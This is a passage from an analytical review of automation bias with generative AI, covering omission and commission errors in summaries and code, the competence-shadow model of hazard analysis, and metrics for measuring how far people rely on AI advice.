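Both sets of experiments resemble Skitka's in important ways. Each question had an answer that the researchers could score, and they planted the errors or selected questions that would produce them. A participant who copied "10 cents" from the chatbot made a commission error in Skitka's sense, because the puzzle in front of her was evidence against that answer.

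Shaw and Nave's contrast depends on treating automation bias as a set of errors. Mosier and Skitka's definition is broader and covers replacing one's own "information seeking and processing" with a shortcut. Working out the price of a ball is information processing, so using AI as a shortcut for it would fit their definition. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which is a disposition rather than a set of errors.

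Handing over judgment didn't begin with chatbots either. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists received a category for each mammogram, a conclusion they would otherwise have had to work out themselves. A chatbot can provide conclusions for almost any question and give reasons for them, so people have many more opportunities to defer. This important change in scale doesn't by itself show that a new mental process is involved.

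To show that generative AI produces a different kind of deference, researchers would need evidence about how people arrived at their answers. Surrender means not deliberating, but a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced gives the same final answer as one who copied it at once. Whether accepting a convincing argument counts as automation bias is a separate question. Researchers could ask participants to explain their answers afterwards, or give them a similar puzzle without the chatbot. They could also give another group the same wrong numbers from a simple program, without an explanation. If that group did just as badly, the case for a special kind of deference to generative AI would be weak.

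Shaw and Nave included one test meant to distinguish surrender from an ordinary shortcut. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, telling them after each puzzle whether they were right should weaken their deference. In the third experiment, participants who received both rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Deference therefore fell considerably, as the shortcut explanation predicts, though the rewards may have produced part of the change. Shaw and Nave emphasise that deference did not disappear, but each person saw only six puzzles with the chatbot available, about three of them with wrong advice, and had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

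The people who deferred most were also those we would expect from the older research. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments, much as those with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions in Beck and colleagues' annotation study. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to be misled. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves connect their results to automation bias, and note that earlier studies reduced commission errors by holding people accountable for accuracy.

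### Whether the effects on confidence and abstention are new

The confidence results add something to the older measures because a count of commission errors does not show how sure people were. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research that found a similar effect with internet search, which led people to overestimate how well they could explain things. They suggest that a chatbot may be worse because it gives one decisive answer, while a search might turn up conflicting sources. This is plausible, but none of their experiments compared chatbots with search.

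Part of the rise in confidence could also be reasonable, because a person who thinks "10 cents" and then sees a chatbot agree has what looks like confirmation. That explanation fits the film questions less well, because the AI's errors there were not designed to match people's first guesses.

Abstention is the strongest candidate for something that the concept of automation bias misses. If everyone must answer, a person who knows nothing will usually be wrong with or without AI, so the experiment won't detect much harm. If people can decline, the experiment also shows whether they still recognise that they don't know. Skitka's students had gauges they could check, but someone who has never seen *Momo* can only recognise that she doesn't know the turtle's colour. Automation bias therefore describes the students' acceptance of a wrong answer better than it describes hers.

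But this could be true of anyone who gets an answer from a source they consider knowledgeable, such as a friend who loves films. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants deferred unusually strongly, because people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. That comparison requires people to have an initial estimate, and many of the participants may not have had one. Giving some participants the same wrong answers from a human adviser or a printed film guide would test the argument more directly. The experiments support using abstention as a measure of overreliance, but they don't show that only generative AI makes people abstain less.

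A chatbot could also decline to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that withheld advice on some personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts became more willing to accept the advice it did give, while others tended to become less willing. The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always appropriate, so the experiment could not show whether people become better at rejecting wrong answers. The main outcome was whether people accepted advice, so the experiment also leaves open whether a chatbot that sometimes says "I don't know" would make its users more willing to say it too.

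## Whether errors in text and code divide into omission and commission

All four views require a way to describe users' errors. Earlier researchers sorted these errors into omission and commission, and could tell the two apart in experiments because they had a fixed list of events that the aid should announce.

When an aid is supposed to announce every event, as in Skitka's flight simulation, its silence amounts to a report that nothing has happened.

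A gap in a summary has no such meaning, because every summary leaves out most of its source. Someone has to decide what the summary should have contained before anyone can call the gap an omission.

### A lease without its break clause

Suppose a woman who wants to rent premises for a café asks a chatbot to summarise the 40-page lease. The summary correctly gives the rent, the deposit and the five-year term, but leaves out the break clause, which lets the landlord end the lease after a year. She signs, spends her savings on a kitchen and loses the premises 18 months later.

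The tenant made an omission error when she signed the lease, because she missed a problem that the summary did not flag. The same act also looks like a commission error, because she relied on a misleading summary. Skitka's students could not make both errors with one response, because they either overlooked an event that the aid had not announced or followed a wrong directive.

Whether this was an omission or a commission error could depend on what she asked the chatbot. If she asked for every clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, her request determined what the answer had to include, so the missing clause is plainly an omission. If she asked whether she could count on staying for five years and the chatbot said yes, the answer was false, and acting on it was a commission error. If she only asked for a summary, neither description is clearly better.

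### Gaps in the output and oversights by the user

The chatbot left the clause out of its summary, and the tenant didn't notice. Only her error can be automation bias. If she had read the lease and found the clause, the summary would still have been incomplete, but she would have made no error.

Medical papers often use "omission" to mean something missing from the AI's output. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, contrasts errors of omission with hallucinations, which it calls errors of commission. *Black Box Warning* mixes this sense of omission with a user's failure to act. It predicts that automation bias will lead to omission errors, but one of its examples is a failure to recommend removing a catheter from a patient with a bloodstream infection. That is a gap in the model's advice, and a doctor makes an omission error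 only if she leaves the catheter in because the advice did not mention it. Counts of what AI summaries leave out therefore do not measure automation bias.

Information can also go missing before the summary is written. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, which discusses AI systems that interview patients, distinguishes a concern the system never asked about from one the patient mentioned but the summary left out. A doctor could find a concern the patient mentioned by reading the conversation, but would have to question the patient again to find one that never came up.

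### Five kinds of fault

The table sorts the main faults in generated text and code by the error that a user makes in accepting them.

| Fault | Example | The user's error | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated fact** | According to the summary, the rent includes water. The lease does not mention water. | Commission | Searching the lease for "water" |
| **Wrong inference from true facts** | The landlord must service the boiler, so the summary concludes that he must also repair it. | Commission | Reading the clause on repairs as well as the one on servicing |
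| **Missing item** | The summary leaves out the break clause. | Omission, if the summary should have included it | Reading the whole lease, or knowing that leases often have break clauses |
| **Misleading emphasis** | The summary covers signage rules in three paragraphs and the break clause in half a line. | Neither clearly fits | Knowing which terms matter most to a café |
| **Code that runs but lacks a safeguard** | A profile page works, but any user can edit anyone's profile. | Both fit | Logging in as one user and trying to edit another's profile |

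A reader can at least look for a fabricated fact in the source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers made 11 comments about invented details of outpatient follow-up. One summary listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, neither of which appeared in the original note. A doctor could detect this error by searching the note for "neurology".

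A check of that sort can miss wrong inferences. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The dose had actually been raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would show worsening control had not yet been repeated. The summary was right that the dose had gone up, so a doctor would have to check the reason for the increase to catch the error.

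Misleading emphasis fits neither category because the text contains nothing false and omits nothing. It is also hard to say whether a fact is missing when it is left out of the section where readers expect it but appears elsewhere. For example, a clinical note's conclusion may mention an examination finding that the examination section omits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that 32% of the facts they traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Their automated checks could not reliably detect when a fact was left out of one section but present in another.

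### Who decides what is missing from a clinical summary

Clinicians disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. But of the 250 candidates, both clinicians accepted 71 and only one accepted another 70, so they disagreed on about half of the omissions that either of them recognised. A different tool, applied to the same summaries, found an agreed omission in only 12, so the result also depended on how the candidates were found.

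Unsurprisingly, published rates vary. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite omission rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters. These figures come from different tasks and standards, so they do not show that one system is ten times worse than another. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, points out that deciding what a clinical record can safely leave out requires judgment.

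Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way. In the set for which they give a breakdown, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. They therefore used the transcripts, rather than doctors' own notes, to list what belongs in a note, which is a stricter standard than a doctor would normally write to. They also needed to grade each fact's importance. Two AI models that graded without written criteria agreed barely more than chance (kappa 0.18), while a different pair using a rubric reached 0.66.

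Fox and colleagues then made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and asked AI judges, models that grade other models' output, to score them. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, worked better. The list helps because it gives the judge specific facts to look for, rather than the open question of whether anything is missing. One version of this method still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, along with 6% of complete notes. Most of the judges ran with their reasoning switched off to save money, so the results may understate what current models can do. Fox's company uses an AI judge in production, which gives it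 a commercial interest in the subject.

### How often people notice

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. If that holds more widely, the difference between missing and false content matters more for automated checking than for human review.

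Bedi and colleagues studied clinicians looking for omissions in AI summaries. Their system marks sentences in the source that seem important but missing from the summary. Without the marks, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With the marks, they found 60.3% themselves, and the clinicians and the system together covered 79.0%, with no increase in review time. The study was preliminary, with only 75 reviews, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It suggests that people can miss about half of the omissions even when their task is to find them.

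Neither result shows how much of the failure comes from relying on AI. People also leave things out of summaries they write themselves, and colleagues who read them may not notice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters scored the AI's version higher in 25 of 70 cases. In those cases, the AI was generally better at including important information, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission.

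User reports also leave out gaps that users don't notice. In the chart review study, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. But the gaps that led a physician to make an omission error would not appear in the comments, because the physician would not have noticed them.

### Missing safeguards in code

Programmers face a similar problem when generated code does what they asked but leaves out security protections they did not ask for. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers use Gemini 2.5 Pro for a programming task of their choice. One option was to write the part of a web application that updates a user's profile. The instructions did not mention security.

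A developer who chose that option noticed at once that the generated code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. Tests in which people edited their own profiles would not have exposed this flaw.

One other developer found a problem beyond the instructions by asking the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. According to the main results, all 14 left security out of their first prompt (a later passage gives 12), although they had just discussed it in an interview. Their knowledge of security therefore did not reliably affect what they asked for. One developer said he would not have been satisfied with the same result at work, so the low stakes may explain part of this.

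The result is hard to express as a rate of omission errors because the developers worked on different tasks and there was no fixed list of flaws for each to find. The study also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that AI caused the oversights. Bappy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues that did have such a group. In that experiment, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

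*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) solves the counting problem by checking every submission for the same five common vulnerabilities. The researchers assigned 159 developers to the paid version of Gemini, the free version or no AI, and asked them to write a program with user accounts. The paid version gave no significant security benefit over the free one. Using the same list makes submissions comparable, but the list doesn't include missing permission checks like the one in the profile code, so a program could pass all five checks and still let users edit one another's data.

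### The competence shadow

Safety engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a machine before anyone uses it. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI's list will look for fewer hazards themselves. One example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI might list collisions and mechanical failures, and an engineer working from that list may never consider that a person with dementia might not understand the robot's warnings.

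Siddique describes four causes. The AI's list shapes what the engineer thinks of as a hazard. Checking the listed items leaves less time to look for others. If she finds a hazard that the AI did not list, she may doubt herself and drop it. Managers who see the AI finish in minutes may also give her less time.

His model can be written simply for one engineer. Let *h* be the share of hazards she would find alone and *a* the share the AI finds. Let *s* be the fraction of her ability to find the remaining hazards that she keeps after the four effects. The share they find together is

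*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

Siddique sets *h* at 0.85 and *a* at 0.65. He assumes that the four effects would separately leave the engineer with 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 of her ability, and multiplies these fractions to get an *s* of about 0.10. Together, she and the AI then find 68% of the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the 85% she would have found alone.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on *s*, and Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering. If *s* were 1, the engineer and the AI would together find about 95% of the hazards. With his values for *h* and *a*, the AI's list does harm only if *s* is below about 0.67, meaning the engineer loses at least a third of her ability to find hazards the list omits.

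The small eye-tracking study of breast screening in Britain offers a rough comparison. When readers saw the AI's prompts, the median share of unflagged cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39%, so they kept a little over half of their ability. A drop that size would still cause harm in Siddique's example, but it is much smaller than the one he assumes, and reading mammograms is a different task from imagining hazards.

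Some of the paper's other figures need correcting. It gives 74% as the share of hazards an AI must find for its help to do no harm, but its own formula gives about 84%. It also reports that people and AI find 88% of hazards when they work separately, compared with 68% when a person reviews the AI's list, but the first figure assumes three analysts and the second only one. With one analyst, the formula for separate work gives 84%, still much better than 68% but slightly worse than the paper's assumed 85% for a person alone.

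Siddique's most practical suggestion is that the engineer write her own list before asking the AI what she missed. His formula gives 90% for this method, but it could not have given less than 85%, because he assumes she keeps everything on her first list. The advice is sensible, but his model is not a test of it.

The model also requires a complete list of hazards, because it measures quality as the share of that list that people find. Siddique himself argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, and that five experienced engineers would analyse the same system in five different ways. An engineer who misses a hazard because the AI did not list it has made an omission error in Skitka's sense, but often nobody will know until there is an accident. Researchers could detect such errors by planting known hazards in a design and comparing engineers who see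 an AI's list with engineers who do not.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a related finding that code reviewers with AI help report a larger number of minor issues but not of serious defects. They suggest that the help may draw attention to the easier problems, which resembles one of Siddique's four causes. But a competence shadow strong enough to do harm should make reviewers find fewer serious defects, and the finding as they report it is only that the number did not rise.

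### Three ways to repair the categories

One way to fix this is to apply the categories to single claims instead of whole answers. The café tenant then makes no commission error when she accepts the correct claim that the lease runs for five years. Missing the break clause counts as an omission error if the clause is on a list of terms that the summary should contain. Bedi and colleagues' system sorts errors in the output similarly, using red flags for unsupported sentences in a summary and blue flags for important sentences missing from it.

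Checking a summary for omissions requires a list of what it should have included, and that list is difficult to make. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which source sentences were important, with human-written summaries as a guide. In one set of hospital discharge records, it classed 61% of the source sentences as important and missing, although the summaries were only a tenth as long as the source. To catch about 90% of these omissions, the system had to show reviewers two-thirds of the source, some 236 sentences per patient, which is so much that a doctor might as well read the record. Shorter lists are possible, but somebody has to choose what goes on them with a particular reader in mind. A claim-by-claim check would also miss misleading emphasis, and it doesn't settle how to score a person who accepts some claims and rejects others.

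Another repair is to classify the user's error by the check that failed. The tenant may never have opened the lease. She may have confirmed every sentence in the summary against it but not looked for anything else. She may have read the break clause without understanding it, or understood it but assumed that the chatbot would have included it if it mattered. A tenant who checked only what was in the summary needs a list of terms that leases usually contain, while one who did not understand the clause needs legal advice. This approach also works for misleading emphasis and for code, where it would separate developers who did not review their code for security from any who reviewed it and failed to recognise the flaw, although both accepted the same unsafe program.

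Classifying errors by what people read requires more evidence than classifying them as omissions or commissions. A signature on a lease, for example, does not show what the tenant read, so researchers would have to record which pages people open or ask them to think aloud, as Bappy and colleagues did.

It is better to keep "missing" and "false" as descriptions of the output, and to describe the user's error by what she failed to check. Dropping the categories of omission and commission and counting bad decisions would be simplest, and would avoid arguing about which error the tenant made, but it would lose a distinction that matters for checking AI output. For example, a hospital that tested an AI judge mostly on false statements could conclude that it worked well and then miss most of the notes that left out a drug allergy.

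## What counts as a correct decision when an answer is partly right

To show that someone relied too much on an AI system, researchers need a way to score that person's decisions. Most existing scores come from experiments in which a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. These scores work well when every answer is either right or wrong. But when a generated report contains eight sound claims and two false ones, the same reader can look careful by one score and careless by another.

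### Scores for a single right answer

Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions. After each one she sees an AI system's answer and may change her own.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Number of questions | Times her final answer matches the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

She gets 65 questions right alone and 76 with help, while the AI gets 80 right.

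The simplest score is agreement:

agreement = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all questions = 84 ÷ 100 = 84%

Researchers can easily measure agreement because they need neither the person's first answer nor a known right answer. But she would have agreed with the AI on 65 questions even if she had ignored it, because their answers matched from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement cannot distinguish reliance from a judgment the person already held.

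The switch fraction leaves those 65 questions out:

switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ questions on which the first answer differed from it = 19 ÷ 35 = 54%

This measure can be calculated from her first answer without knowing the correct one, so it shows how often she deferred but not whether she was right to.

A negative consultation happens when wrong advice leads someone to change a right first answer to a wrong one. To count these, researchers need to know both the person's first answer and the right answer. She has four, which is 4% of all questions but 40% of the ten on which a negative consultation was possible. Published rates can therefore differ a great deal depending on which total researchers divide by.

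Schemmer and colleagues (2023) use two scores together, and these also require both a first answer and a right one:

relative AI reliance = changes to right advice ÷ questions on which her first answer was wrong and the advice right = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ questions on which her first answer was right and the advice wrong = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

A person who always follows the AI scores 100% and 0%, and one who never does scores 0% and 100%. A person who relied on it perfectly would score 100% on both.

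Many researchers instead count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. By that count, she accepted 14 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones, so she seems to have relied on the AI too much, even though she would have done better by always following it. This contradiction arises because she had already given 10 of the 14 wrong answers herself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* identifies the same contradiction in published experiments.

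Two scores also show whether an intervention helps people judge advice or only makes them more reluctant to take it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three interventions on 400 people, who had a language model's advice while they solved reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and made numerical estimates. Blanchard and colleagues describe the interventions as a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Bo and colleagues found that the interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

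Suppose a warning makes the woman in the example switch to the AI's answer 10 times instead of 15 when it is right, and twice instead of four times when it is wrong. Her relative self-reliance rises from 60% to 80%, but her relative AI reliance falls from 60% to 40%, and she gets 73 questions right instead of 76. A study that reported only how often she accepted wrong advice would show an improvement.

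### From right or wrong to percentages

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Calculating the weight requires the first estimate but not the right answer. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It exceeds 1 if the person overshoots the advice and falls below 0 if they move away from it.

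Some researchers use a version that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and their remaining distance from the advice. However, it doesn't show whether they moved toward the advice or away from it. In the example, a person who moves toward the advice, from 20 to 25, scores 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.25, and one who moves away from it, from 20 to 10, scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25.

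In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of score to the same data. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time seeing an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a cell detector, not a generative model, but the experiment shows how the idea of a wrong answer changes when answers can be more or less wrong.

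To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues had to turn percentages into right and wrong answers. They used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing, and treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is 38 divided by 560.

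That figure depends heavily on the threshold. Moving from 23% to 26% when the true value is 24% counts as an error, but moving from 32% to 80% when the true value is 30% does not. The threshold is a reasonable choice for deciding whether to run a sequencing test, but another use of the same estimates would need a different threshold and give a different rate. The 560 also include every case in which the expert's first estimate was wrong or the AI was right, so the rate must be higher than 7% among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

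Whether the AI helped depends on which score is used. By the threshold, joining the AI did harm more often than good (38 cases to 29). But the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The two measures also give different results for time pressure. There were 19 negative consultations with the time limit and 19 without it, which suggests that the limit made no difference. But the experts' average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. These groups are small, so the difference in error is only suggestive.

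On average, the experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, a normalised weight of 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues call this pull a moderate anchoring effect. They also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 50% is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The average weight therefore doesn't show that the experts relied too much on the AI. It is more worrying that they still moved towards the AI's estimates when its advice was poor, though by less.

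All these scores are based on the assumption that, without the AI, the expert's second estimate would have been the same as the first. But people who judge an image by eye can give different answers on different days, and no group made its second estimates without the AI. Some of the 38 negative consultations may result from ordinary variation around the 25% threshold.

### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

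*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares what people achieve with what they could have achieved, instead of counting wrong answers. It defines the reliance level as the chance that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which is the switch fraction written as a probability.

Suppose Ann and Ben each face 100 yes-or-no questions on which their own answer differs from the AI's. Sixty of the questions are about a subject the AI handles well. The AI is right on 90% of those and on 30% of the other 40. Each correct answer earns one point.

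Someone who had to choose between always following the AI and never following it should always follow it, and would expect 54 + 12 = 66 points, the baseline *R*₀. Someone who followed the AI only on its good subject would expect 54 + 28 = 82 points, the benchmark *R*. The difference of 16 points, Δ, is the most anyone can gain by judging when to follow the AI.

Ann follows the AI on 90 questions, all 60 in its good subject and 30 in its bad one. Ben follows it on 60, which is the right number, but 10 of those are in the bad subject. Both have an expected score of 70 points.

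To separate their mistakes, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*ₘ, the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the person in question did. If *B* is the person's actual score, then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ Δ

| | Times AI followed | *R*ₘ | *B* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 90 | 70 | 70 | 75% | 0% |
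| **Ben** | 60 | 82 | 70 | 0% | 75% |

Ann knows where the AI is weak but still follows it too often. Ben follows it as often as he should, but sometimes on the wrong questions. A general warning might help Ann, but Ben needs to know which subjects the AI handles badly.

Even a perfect decision-maker in this example would accept six wrong answers and reject 12 right ones, because nobody can foresee every error. Under the usual count, the six wrong answers accepted would be cases of overreliance. The framework also measures losses in points instead of mistakes, so researchers can assign a larger loss to a dangerous error than to a trivial one. It counts only a small loss when someone chooses the AI's answer over their own and the two were almost equally likely to be right.

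The framework is harder to apply to generated text because it requires a first answer from the person, a known right answer and an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right in each kind of case. It also allows only two choices, the person's own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps half of a chatbot's report.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One reason people combine advice badly is correlation neglect, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as treating one's own evidence and the AI's as independent when they are not. Suppose a man has read a hotel's reviews and asks a chatbot whether to book. If the chatbot bases its answer on the same reviews and he treats that answer as independent evidence, he counts the reviews twice.

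*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who makes a yes-or-no decision by adding her own evidence to the AI's, each with a weight. The result depends on the overlap, λ, which is the share of the AI's evidence she already has. It also depends on how aware she is of the overlap and on her trust, β, which multiplies the weight she gives the AI. Kong and colleagues connect misplaced trust to Guo's reliance loss, and unawareness of the overlap to discrimination loss.

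If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone whenever the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2. If she trusts the AI fully (β = 1), that means an overlap of more than half. The harm can be small. By the paper's formula, a worker who trusts the AI fully and shares 90% of its evidence would at worst drop from 76% accuracy alone to about 75% with the AI. If she and the AI are equally capable, counting the shared evidence twice doesn't change her answers, but it makes her too sure of them.

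Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The final sample had 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it (β = 0.285). People with GPT-4o answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone.

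*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT news report, opens with the danger that people won't realise an AI is repeating what they already know. The model shows that this can happen, but the ChatBench data show little sign of it. With trust as low as Kong and colleagues measured, the overlap would have to exceed 86% to do harm, and they estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The data also ruled out complete neglect of the overlap. Evidence for this neglect is better in medicine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also neglected how much the predictions overlapped with what they already knew.

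Kong and colleagues also simulated a decision rule for questions where the person and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' ability to read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. A benchmark that leaves out the text of the response may therefore underestimate how well a careful reader can decide.

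### Ten claims, two of them wrong

Suppose a school cook asks a chatbot for a report on a new sauce. The report makes ten claims, each in a 20-word sentence. Eight are right. The two wrong claims are that the sauce contains no peanuts, when it does, and that a jar costs £2.10, when it costs £2.15. She deletes one of the wrong claims and keeps the other nine claims.

To weight her mistakes by harm, suppose the false peanut claim would do 99 units of harm and the wrong price one unit.

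| Score | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Report as a whole** | Her version still contains a false claim | She failed |
| **Claim by claim** | 9 of 10 decisions right | She did well |
| **Weighted by harm, if she kept the wrong price** | 99% of the harm prevented | She did very well |
| **Weighted by harm, if she kept the peanut claim** | 1% of the harm prevented | She failed almost completely |
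| **Edit distance** | 10% of the text changed | She used nearly all of the report |

Scoring the report as a whole is too harsh on a cook who kept the wrong price, because a report with one trivial mistake fails just like a report full of dangerous mistakes. Fewer people will pass as reports get longer.

Scoring claim by claim is too generous, because someone who accepted everything without reading it would get 80%. The score also depends on how an assessor divides up the text. If he splits each of the eight sound claims in two, the cook's score rises from 9 out of 10 to 17 out of 18, or 94%, though she did nothing differently. Separate rates for sound and faulty claims are better. The cook kept all of the sound claims and half of the faulty ones, and splitting the sound claims doesn't change either figure.

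The school cares about harm, but somebody has to set the weights, preferably before seeing which errors people miss. The weights also depend on the reader. For example, the peanut claim matters less in a kitchen that serves nobody with an allergy.

Edit distance is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the AI's text into the user's, here divided by the length of the longer text. The cook deleted 20 of 200 words, so her edit distance is 0.10. It can be calculated without knowing the right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it as one measure of how much of a draft people adopt. But if she had deleted only the word "no" before "peanuts", the distance would have been 0.005, even though this is the most valuable change she could make. If she had reworded every sentence but left both errors in, the distance would have been large. Ibrahim and colleagues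 also suggest comparing the meanings of the two texts, which should show when reworded text still means the same thing but may miss the effect of a single "no".

The switch fraction, negative consultations and Schemmer's two scores don't apply to the cook, because she had no first opinion on most of the ten claims. Researchers could ask her ten questions about the sauce before she sees the report, but a question about whether it contains peanuts, for example, would tell her what to look for and so change the behaviour they want to measure.

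### Rubrics and all-or-nothing tasks

A rubric is a list of things an answer should contain, with marks for each. It suits long answers because it gives partial credit. If assessors write it in advance, they cannot adjust the marks to fit the results. Rubrics also help assessors agree, as the AI models did when they graded the importance of facts in clinical notes.

Good parts of an answer can make up for bad ones, however. Suppose a rubric gives three marks for the right diagnosis, four for the evidence and three for the next steps. A doctor who copies a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot but argues well and orders sensible tests could score seven, while one who reaches the right diagnosis alone but explains it briefly could score six. In Qazi's trial, the gap between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice was smaller on the rubric than on the leading diagnosis. The measures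 differ in other ways, but we would expect a smaller gap if some of the rubric's marks were for parts of the answer that the planted errors did not affect.

Assessors could make some items compulsory, so a report that is wrong about peanuts would fail even if everything else in it is right. They could also mark the parts of an answer affected by a planted error separately from the rest.

Researchers can avoid partial credit by choosing a task in which only complete success counts. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this with diagrams in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. In the study, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it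 produced the right diagram.

A bid measures reliance before the person has seen any output, and requires no first answer. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant, though Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off more. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams did show a less favourable change in how useful they expected AI to be, so attitude and behaviour again diverged.

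Participants also seem to have adjusted their bids too little for the error rate. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents here, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could do it well. Still, they appear to have undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one, which looks more like underreliance than overreliance.

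### Accepting code and keeping it

Coding assistants make it easy to count how many suggestions programmers accept, but a programmer may accept a suggestion just to see whether it runs. Suppose she accepts 100 lines, deletes 40 before submitting her work, and replaces another 15 when a colleague reviews it. Only 45 of the accepted lines remain, so the count of 100 greatly overstates how much she let the AI determine the program.

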